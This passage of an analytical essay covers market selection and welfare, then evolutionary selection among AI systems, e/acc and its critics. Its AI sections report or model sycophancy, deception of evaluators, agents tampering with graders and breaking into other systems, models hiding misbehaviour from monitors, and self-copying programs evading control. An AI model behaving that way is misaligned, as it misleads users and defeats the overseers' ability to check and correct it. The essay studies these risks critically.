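The evidence about TikTok users is weaker than the table suggests. In the choices involving money, 60% of them put a negative value on the platform's existence, but only 33% said in the survey that they would prefer a world without it. Four weeks off on one campus may also appeal to people as a short break, even if they wouldn't want a world without the product. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organizes collective breaks from social media, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

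College students may also be unusual. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, chosen to represent the country's internet users. On average, they valued each platform at between $78 and $101 a month, which adds up to between $53 billion and $215 billion a year per platform. The average for Instagram was $91, almost twice what the students asked. But the survey measured the value of access while other people stay on the platform, so even large amounts don't rule out a trap.

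### Those who cannot pay

Customers with more money have more influence on which products survive. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds about 50 times as much wellbeing for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $50,000. Yet a firm that earns a dollar from either of them can grow by the same amount.

The drug eflornithine cures a form of sleeping sickness, a fatal disease that mostly affects poor people in rural Africa. Its maker stopped producing it for that purpose in the mid-1990s because it was unprofitable. In 2000, a cream containing the same drug went on sale in the United States to slow the growth of women's facial hair. Production for sleeping sickness resumed the following year, after campaigning by Médecins Sans Frontières and an agreement between the manufacturer and the World Health Organization. More broadly, Belen Pedrique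 and colleagues (2013) found that 4% of the new drugs and vaccines approved between 2000 and 2011 were for neglected diseases, which made up 11% of the world's disease burden.

Animals have no money, so a hen's condition affects a farm's survival only through what people will pay or what the law requires. In 2008, when cage-free eggs had less than a tenth of the market, more than 63% of California's voters supported a ban on cramped cages for hens. Some of these voters may have been unwilling to pay more for eggs. But it can be reasonable to vote for the law and still buy the cheaper eggs, because a shopper who pays extra for cage-free eggs helps very few hens, while a law changes conditions for millions.

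People who aren't born yet can't buy anything either. Ownership protects them to some extent, because an owner who cuts down a forest loses the price that a later buyer would have paid for it. This protection is weaker over long periods, because at an interest rate of 5%, a $1 million loss a hundred years from now is equivalent to losing about $7,600 today. There is no such protection for the atmosphere, because nobody can sell it.

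### What reputation and competition can repair

Markets can remedy some of these failures. Michael Luca found that an extra star on the review site Yelp raised the revenue of independent restaurants in Seattle by 5–9%, so diners reward quality that others have reported. Competition can also improve quality. David Matsa (2011) found that competition from Walmart made large American supermarket chains run out of products about a third less often.

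Sellers can corrupt reviews, but often only for a while. Sherry He and colleagues (2022) followed about 1,500 products on Amazon whose sellers had bought fake reviews. Ratings and sales rose at first, but one-star reviews multiplied after the sellers stopped buying them. Reviews therefore work well against bad bread and faulty kettles. They do little about pollution, because customers write them, rather than everyone the pollution harms. Gabaix and Laibson used a model to show why exposing hidden fees may not help an honest seller.

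People who know they lack self-control can buy help. Allcott and colleagues report that the market for apps that limit screen time has grown considerably since 2020. But people rarely use the limits built into phones and platforms. These limits are often hard to find, and users can override most of them immediately. In the 2020 experiment, the researchers guided participants through setting limits, which probably increased the limits' effect.

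Escaping a collective trap requires an agreement among many people. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents to promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. The promise takes effect only when ten families in the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined. This design suits a school but is much harder to organize for a platform with a billion users.

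### Liability, regulation and their failures

Lawsuits can make harm expensive for the firm that causes it. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has appealed, arguing that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app." Meta took in $6 million about every 16 minutes in 2025, so one such verdict gives it little reason to change.

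Meta also faces thousands of similar lawsuits. In August, it agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, about a month's revenue, and to adopt safety features for teenagers, including a hard cap on daily use (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The reforms are tied to similar action by TikTok and YouTube (Associated Press' account of the settlement, 2026). A platform that restricted teenagers on its own could lose them to its rivals, so a rule that covers all the platforms is more likely to last. In October, Meta also settled with a teenager during another trial (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*). None of this yet shows that teenagers are better off.

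Regulation has a better record on pollution and hidden fees. Stephen Holland and colleagues (2020) estimated that annual damage from American power stations' emissions, including climate damage, fell from $245 billion in 2010 to $133 billion in 2017. Environmental rules and cheap natural gas both contributed to the fall. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2015) estimated that a 2009 American law saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year by limiting credit card fees that they tended to overlook. They found no sign that banks had made up the loss by charging more interest. Since May 2025, a federal rule has required sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging in the United States to show the full price from the start, so honest sellers are no longer at a disadvantage.

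Australia's attempt to keep children off social media has had much less effect so far. Since December 2025, major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. University of Newcastle researchers followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms three months later. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that a separate study by Australia's internet regulator found the share of children with accounts had fallen from 52% to 42%. The regulator blamed the platforms for ineffective age checks. It also found that parents had become less aware of what their children were doing online, according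 to Asharq Al-Awsat's 2026 report on the study. Three months is a short trial, and better enforcement might help.

A government can also enforce a rule successfully and still do harm. American law requires fuel suppliers to blend in biofuels, mostly ethanol made from maize, partly to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Tyler Lark and colleagues (2022) estimated that ethanol produced under this rule probably caused at least 24% more emissions than petrol, because farmers ploughed up more land and used more fertilizer. Other researchers dispute the figure. But maize growers gain from the rule whatever its effect on the climate, and they can vote and lobby, which most of the people who will live with the climate in 2100 can't yet do.

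## Selection among AI systems

Developers build each new AI model with code, data and methods from earlier ones, other companies adapt it to their own tasks, and rivals imitate the products that sell. The resulting versions differ, and some spread much further than others, so Lewontin's conditions hold for AI as they do for firms. A version might spread because it is useful, cheap or charming, or perhaps one day because it can copy itself.

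Selection among AI systems could cause several kinds of harm, and evidence of one kind is little evidence of the others. A chatbot that flatters people can harm its users while its maker can still switch it off, whereas a program that copies itself onto other people's computers is out of its maker's control even if it hasn't hurt anyone yet. Selection could also make life worse for the AI systems themselves, if they have experiences.

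### Why competition might favour selfish AI

The best-known warning is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become the dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures. If both are true, the most influential AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) will probably be selfish.

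"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a design at the expense of others, whether or not it is intentional. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. This definition is very broad, since it would also cover a tractor that replaces farm workers.

In his main example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it should usually earn more, and other companies will copy it. How much more it earns depends on enforcement. If an offence brings in $1,000 and regulators catch one offence in ten, breaking the law is profitable on average only if the fine is below $10,000.

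Selection can also favour systems that are hard to switch off. A company can easily drop an AI system that does one small job, but not one that runs its payroll, orders and email. The second system lasts longer and leaves more successors, although neither wants to survive.

The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. In an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked why someone who put the chance of doom above 80% had offered a string of verbal arguments instead of a model. He wanted any such model to assume that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and that most people don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. He also wanted it to assume that people can reward AI systems for results, as they do with employees, and stop investing in those that shirk.

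Both assumptions are reasonable, and the first is already true. But a system can please its users without being good for them, and Hendrycks had raised this problem himself. People reward an AI system for answers they believe are right, so when people are mistaken, they reward the system for agreeing with them.

### Domesticated or feral

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions also hold for dogs, which breeders have made meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. Blind selection produces selfish animals, but when people control reproduction, the result depends on what they want. So far, people decide which AI systems to develop, release and retire.

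Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction, just as some breeders select dogs for viciousness. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral, reproducing without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, they could become selfish and very dangerous.

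Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition amounts to this kind of selection. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards and accidents are expensive. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, legal settlements over the airline's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than either, since it has far more uses and engineers understand its inner workings less well.

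The airline comparison works best for harm to users. Passengers are on the plane, so they have a strong reason to avoid a careless airline. Someone who uses an AI agent to write fraudulent emails has no such reason, because the harm falls on the people who receive them.

Another difficulty is that a selfish AI system that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without its designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to that argument, but deceptive behaviour could also spread without any selfish motive, simply because evaluators prefer its results.

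### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a new version of the warning in PNAS. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

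*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives reasons to doubt that AI developers can stay in control as animal breeders have. Animal breeding has mostly changed traits that don't affect people's ability to control the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. Even an organism with no intelligence can be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects.

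They also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are running without permission, and 100 of them have a change that helps them hide. A sweep that removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 10% of the hidden ones leaves 9,999 ordinary copies and 90 hidden ones. After three sweeps, one ordinary copy and 73 hidden ones remain. If the survivors can multiply, the next population will be much harder to find.

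In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on the article, Boudry answers that greater ability doesn't by itself create a desire to escape. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players and are no harder to control than before. The article's most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better versions become parents of new ones. Boudry considers this breeding, because people chose the programming tests that largely decide which agents reproduce.

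The two sides also disagree about markets in which many parties select AI systems. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. The PNAS article compares this to ecology, because platforms may select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders, and that most crops and dogs arose this way. He accepts that such breeding can harm society, and compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes.

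For users, that concession matters more than the choice of label. A person who becomes dependent on a manipulative chatbot is just as badly off whether a company or blind selection made it manipulative. The label matters more for loss of control, because a company that selects deliberately, as a breeder does, can stop.

In *Domesticated, not feral*, a formal comment in PNAS, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but said the article overstated how close we are to it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle in *Reply to Boudry*, arguing that it would be wrong to wait for certainty when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

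Müller and colleagues argue more specifically that breeders must increasingly judge AI by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. A system that fails catastrophically once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, but it would fail about a thousand times in a billion real tasks. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but say they make a shift to an ecosystem scenario possible.

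Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He thinks the likely result is a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defence. Decades of malware without a global catastrophe are some evidence for this, although human programmers have so far devised most of malware's new techniques.

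### An experiment with bankrupt agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tests what competition does to a population of AI agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each round, all the agents had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

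Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy condition, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the token condition, it instead paid one unit for each token (piece of a word) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

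A third, neutral condition had no money and removed two randomly chosen agents each round. Their replacements got rewritten prompts from randomly chosen agents. This condition shows what repeated rewriting does without selection. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
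|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain the direction of change. With fines, an agent breaks even at 80% accuracy, so the average agent lost 215 units a round at the start and earned 70 at the end. With charges for tokens, an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt after five rounds. Agents in this market save money by not writing out their working, and they are not fined for mistakes.

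Selecting for low token use also made accuracy collapse, much as breeding animals for one trait has spread health problems. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, because the model gets more sums right when it works through them in writing. The prompts changed accordingly, with one from the token condition beginning "You are a silent calculator" and one from the accuracy condition including "Double-check your calculations".

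Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, by 29 points, about half as much as in the accuracy condition. With only ten runs, that rise could have been due to chance, but the model may also tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. In terms of the Price equation, this would be a change during transmission. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition, and significantly lower with token charges. The extra tokens in the accuracy condition were not clearly due to selection.

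Selection was also severe with token charges. In eight of the ten runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have planned to cut corners. This supports Hendrycks's point that harmful behaviour can spread without intent. It also supports Boudry and Friederich, because the people who set the payment rule determined the outcome, and one of their rules produced accurate agents. Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, so the experiment is more relevant to work they can't easily check, such as legal research or medical advice. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model and didn't try a market that charged for both errors and tokens, which would be closer to most real ones.

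### Selection by human approval

When answers are hard to check, approval often replaces accuracy as the basis for selection. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University had language models write sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models on the versions the audiences preferred. A 6.3% increase in purchases came with 14% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

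The models became less honest even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. But the audiences were other language models, which may be easier to fool than people, or fooled by different things. The percentages are relative increases, so the largest could reflect a low starting point.

A real case had occurred a few months earlier, in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it praised users' ideas and endorsed their doubts and impulses almost regardless of merit. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that something was off, but users in a trial seemed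 to like the new version, and OpenAI released it.

Approval shaped the model's answers in training and then, in the trial, helped one version replace another. The outcome also supports the domestication view, since the company noticed the problem and reversed it. But it noticed because the flattery was blatant and users mocked it in public, so it might have kept a model that agreed with people only slightly too often.

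### When deception spreads

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, supplies one of the models that Cowen asked for. Each AI program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's successors get. That allocation is the program's fitness. If y(m) is the amount of program m in one generation, f(m) its fitness and Q(n, m) the chance that it designs program n, the amount of n in the next generation is

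Q(n, m) × f(m) × y(m), added up over all programs m

Genetic mutations are mostly small, but an AI program may design a successor very different from itself. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree, in which no program ever reappears by chance.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program designs only one successor, slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever, because people have no better program to select. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average growth rate of a program's whole line of descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit each, A's line grows to 3 and stays there, while B's line doubles each generation, to 2, then 4, then 8.

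Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Suppose the limit is 2 and 10% of each program's successors are locked copies. Unlocked programs then grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation, because a tenth of their successors are locked. Locked copies of the best programs nearly double each generation, so they take over. If fitness has no limit, programs with low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers.

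The same theorem implies that selection can also favor deception. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving its evaluators, and that the two evolve independently. Under the same conditions, selection maximizes both. If the best honest program has a fitness of 10 and deception adds 2, the deceptive version grows 1.2 times as fast. If the two versions start in equal numbers, the deceptive one makes up more than 97% of their combined population after 20 generations.

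No program in this model needs a selfish motive, which answers the objection that the argument is circular. But the model includes no penalty for getting caught. If people cut off every deceptive program they detect, detecting one in six would erase the advantage in this example, since 12 × 5/6 is 10. Selection would then favour deception that is harder to detect.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the specific reward for deceiving people. Pilgrim's experiment shows the limits of this advice, because accuracy collapsed even though a token count is perfectly objective. AI agents can also attack the test. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI involving about 1,200 agents, much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with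 the grading system, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### When helping people pays

Harris's model holds people's choices fixed, but in a model by Lo and Zhao, who work on finance at MIT, people and AI affect each other's growth. An "aligned" copy of an AI system uses some of its resources to help people, while a "self-directed" copy uses them all to replicate itself. If the help benefits people in general, who then support AI in general, an AI lineage that contributes nothing gains as much from that support as one that helps, so helping uses resources without giving a lineage any competitive advantage.

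Copies of the same AI system have the same weights and often the same infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. People may then choose to restore the systems that have helped them, which can give those systems an advantage.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.5. In one generation out of ten, everything fails, and people restore each aligned copy but no self-directed ones. If a lineage keeps a fraction a of its copies aligned, it grows over ten generations by a factor of

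(2 − 0.5a)⁹ × a

A fully self-directed lineage dies out at the first failure. A fully aligned one grows about 38-fold, but growth peaks at about 79-fold when 40% of the copies are aligned. Selection therefore favours some alignment, but less than people might want.

Now suppose half of the self-directed copies also recover after a failure, either because they can restore themselves or because people restore them by mistake. The fully self-directed lineage then grows 256-fold, more than any mixture, and selection eliminates alignment. Lo and Zhao find thresholds for this outcome in their full model, both in how accurately people choose what to restore and in how well AI can manage without people.

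People's side of the arrangement can also fail, because checking which systems deserve support takes effort while everyone shares the benefits. Those who leave the checking to others do better, like the defectors in the earlier example. In the model, the human population may still shrink even if some alignment survives. The most hopeful result is that AI lineages that can't restore themselves decline along with the people they depend on, which stops them from eliminating humanity.

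Harsher penalties don't reliably improve behaviour. Suppose a system loses 1 unit by behaving well and 2 units by evading evaluation, which always works, but evaluators wrongly penalize 5% of well-behaved systems. If the penalty is 10 units, a well-behaved system loses 1.5 on average, less than it would lose by evading. If the penalty is 40, it loses 3 on average, so evading is the better choice. A very small penalty also fails, because a system then loses less by misbehaving openly than by behaving well or evading. Lo and Zhao also cite an experiment in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it.

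Like Harris's theorems, these results follow from assumptions, and nobody has measured the quantities that would show which case we are in. They do show that Cowen's first assumption isn't enough, because people who prefer helpful AI can still select something else if they can't recognize help or if their support stops mattering.

### Developers in a race

Developers also compete with one another, and a company that falls behind may relax its standards. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this pressure by pairing people in a game. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. A player who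 always chose unsafe development faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were common even at a maximum risk of 90%.

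The opponent's choices mattered more. In the fullest statistical model, which covers 338 players, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, and those who were behind took more risks, though this pattern was weaker and depended on their previous choices. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need a new test.

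Every pair faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. The players also bore the risk themselves, whereas an AI company may impose much of its risk on others and so have less reason to be careful. But a company also has regulators, employees and a reputation to consider. If the exploratory findings hold up, one developer's shortcuts make the next developer's more likely, and a human breeder under that pressure may select for speed even when they would prefer not to.

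### Who does the selecting now

Harris says AI already plays a substantial and growing part in designing new AI. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter responding to the PNAS article, describes one example, Continual Harness, an agent that can rewrite its own prompt, skills and memory while running. This can be combined with updates to the underlying model.

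Lo and Zhao point out that people still have considerable influence over which AI systems get deployed, funded and copied. The present arrangement therefore resembles Harris's model, in which AI designs and people allocate, and it meets Boudry and Friederich's definition of domestication. But when AI agents also run the tests and summarize the results, the people who make the final decision rely on evidence that AI has produced. They still control the systems' reproduction but may become less able to use that control well.

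Rana and Singh propose checking directly for the missing parts of an evolutionary process. An assessor would ask whether a system can copy itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in the copies, and whether it can modify them. The assessor would also examine what makes some versions spread and what the system can access, such as cloud computers or company accounts. Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry, as breeders do, and no system could acquire computing power or deploy itself without supervision.

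Some elements of evolution by selection already exist in AI systems, including self-copying in experiments and self-modification in Continual Harness. Nobody has yet documented a population of AI systems that operates outside human control, passes on its differences and changes through selection over many generations. There is much stronger evidence that selection can harm users, because selecting for approval has already produced flattery in a product that hundreds of millions of people were using.

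### Would selection be good for AI?

Some people welcome the prospect of AI replacing humanity as the next stage of evolution. Hendrycks objects that unrestrained selection would not be good for AI either. Competing AI systems could get into arms races like those among animals, and suffer as a result.

Selection among AI systems affects their wellbeing only if they can have good or bad experiences. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models can't. Living things must constantly rebuild themselves or die, and selection has given them drives that help them do so. Language models produce text for others and lose nothing when they do it badly. On this view, they have no drive to preserve themselves and nothing to suffer from. If so, bankruptcy did not harm the agents in Pilgrim's market.

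Even if today's models have no drives, that offers limited reassurance about control. The RNA in Spiegelman's test tube had no drives either, yet the variant that resisted the chemical took over. We also can't infer from today's models what would happen if AI systems escaped human control. Selection would then favour systems that maintained and defended themselves. That is closer to the condition from which Heylighen thinks values arise, though he also thinks suffering requires a vulnerable body.

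If AI systems can feel, selecting them by human approval makes their wellbeing harder to judge than that of animals that people breed. Users may prefer an assistant that sounds cheerful, so cheerful-sounding versions would spread whether or not they were content. A hen's distress shows in her feathers and hormones, but a chatbot's statements about its wellbeing are part of what people are selecting.

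## The argument for leaving competition unsteered

Effective accelerationism started on Twitter in May 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* set out its reasoning later that year. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as Beff Jezos, wrote it with Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Physics favours matter that captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. Life, evolution and intelligence are all cases of this tendency.
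2. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Under capitalism, resources flow to those with utility to civilization.
3. By Fisher's theorem, average fitness changes faster when fitness varies more, so a civilization should keep its variance high.
4. Regulators can't understand such a complex system well enough to control it, and their controls reduce variance. A steered civilization therefore falls behind in the long run.
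5. More intelligent systems will win, and unconscious "zombie" intelligence is no cause for worry because conscious forms will outcompete it.
6. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) reached similar political conclusions while relying much less on physics. "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution," he wrote. But he judges markets by what they do for people, whereas Verdon wants a standard that isn't centred on humans. Neither has changed his position much. Verdon's slogan in a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold was "accelerate or die", and in a June 2026 interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, Andreessen argued that AI will expand human abilities rather than replace them.

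### Dissipative adaptation

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who called his idea dissipative adaptation. It builds on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks derived for systems in contact with surroundings at temperature T:

chance of a path / chance of the same path in reverse = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat released along the path and k is Boltzmann's constant. A change that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse. But *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that a path that is more likely than its own reverse is not necessarily more likely than a different path.

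Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived a formula for comparing two outcomes, A and B, that a system could reach from the same starting point:

ln(P_A/P_B) = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for outcome A minus the value for outcome B. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as that outcome, R is the chance of going back to the starting state in the same time, Ψ is the average heat released (in units of kT), and Φ is a correction for fluctuations in that heat. England's tendency is that, if Ω and R are the same for both outcomes, the system is more likely to reach the one that releases more heat more reliably.

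In most comparisons they differ. Suppose A releases 10 units of heat and B releases 2, but a high energy barrier gives A a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, while B has a one-in-ten chance. If Ω is equal and the heat doesn't fluctuate, A gains 8 from its extra heat and loses 19.5 through R, so B is 100,000 times as likely. Similarly, a wooden table would release a lot of heat by burning, but it doesn't burn until something ignites it.

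England knew that reality is more complicated. He wrote in a 2015 paper, quoted by a commenter on the essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, that his account "should seem like too simple an idea to be true". Perunov and colleagues argued for a general tendency in driven matter, living or not, and didn't derive natural selection from it. Verdon and Bayeslord's claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures with more energy capture goes well beyond this. Selection can also favour using less energy. Bacterial spores survive for years on almost none, and some cave fish have lost their eyes, probably in part because eyes use a lot of energy.

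### From captured energy to human good

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* first uses "utility" to mean whatever helps living matter preserve and replicate itself. It then uses the word to mean usefulness to civilization, and later the value a new technology turns out to have in a free market, which sounds like a benefit to people. The physics could apply only to the first meaning, but most readers will care about the last. A coal-fired power station, for example, captures a great deal of energy and helps an economy grow, but its smoke shortens the lives of people downwind.

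Verdon was more explicit on Manifold, where he described pleasure and pain as a "biased and noisy estimator" of an organism's chances of persisting and proposed measuring progress by captured free energy instead. He is largely right about where feelings come from, since selection shaped them as signals, but it doesn't follow that they matter only as signals. Hardly anyone thinks morphine is worthless to a dying patient, even if it does nothing to prolong the patient's life.

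Verdon also objects that maximizing pleasure leads to slot machines, TikTok and drugs. That is a fair objection to crude hedonism, but companies competing for customers built slot machines and TikTok. He also appeals to human welfare himself when he predicts that an accelerating world would have longer and better lives, or that spreading AI widely would prevent wars. If these predictions are true, they are good reasons to accelerate, but testing them requires evidence about people's lives, which a measure of energy can't provide.

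### Fisher's theorem and variance

Fisher's theorem covers only heritable differences and only part of the change in average fitness, so average fitness can fall even while the theorem holds. Verdon and Bayeslord leave out both qualifications. The theorem describes how fast selection works, but it does not show that the result is good.

Suppose half of an industry's capital belongs to firms that dump their waste and grow by 8% a year, and half to firms that treat it and grow by 4%. After 20 years, the dumpers have 68% of the capital. If dumping let them grow by 12% instead, the initial variance in growth would be four times as large, and they would have 81%. A law against dumping removes this variance but leaves firms free to compete on price and quality.

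Competition can destroy variance too, as it did among the simulated AI agents that had to pay for tokens. Breaking up a monopoly may therefore increase variance, even though it is a form of regulation.

The value of variance also depends on whether failures stay contained. On Manifold, Verdon compared acceleration to investing, where people who take calculated risks grow richer than those who stay out of the market. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 companies, and each has a 5% chance of returning $50 million and otherwise returns nothing. The expected profit is $150 million, even though about 95 of the companies fail. But if each of 100 new technologies had a 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving them all.

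The host, Steve Hsu, suggested that Verdon's critics would accept plenty of variance if they could limit the worst outcomes for humans. Verdon replied that they can't limit those outcomes without also losing disruptive innovation, which comes from the same extremes. This may be true of rules that cover all research, but a narrow restriction, such as a company's refusal to sell smallpox DNA, doesn't prevent unrelated inventions such as better batteries.

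### Would conscious minds win?

Verdon and Bayeslord offer no evidence that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones. The best evidence for that claim is that consciousness exists in animals, which suggests that it helped them or came with something that did. But machines may not need it, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how competition could eliminate consciousness. He imagined minds that run on computers and can hand over their mental functions to specialized modules, much as a company outsources its accounting. If standard modules are cheaper and better, the minds that outsource the most will do best. Eventually there might be a thriving economy of modules in which nobody experiences anything. In another scenario, minds remain conscious but give up play, art and conversation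 because these no longer help them compete. Bostrom presented both scenarios only as possibilities.

A small difference in resource use would be enough for unconscious systems to displace conscious ones. If unconscious systems multiply 1% faster per generation and the two kinds start in equal numbers, conscious systems make up less than 1% of the total after 500 generations. If conscious systems multiply 1% faster instead, unconscious systems nearly disappear. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, so the reassurance in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* has no basis.

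Bostrom thought that avoiding such outcomes might require a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government. Verdon thinks a world government with a singleton AI would become totalitarian. That danger is real and is a good reason to prefer weaker forms of coordination, but it doesn't make consciousness any more likely to survive without coordination.

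### From what spreads to what is good

Even if all the factual claims were true, it wouldn't follow that people should help the process along. Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", argued in *Social Statics* (1851) against state relief for the poor, partly because he thought hardship improved society in the long run. But Spencer still judged right and wrong by happiness. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he argued that evolution ties pleasure to whatever sustains life. This is an empirical claim, and the evidence on fear, chronic pain and fading satisfaction suggests the link is weak.

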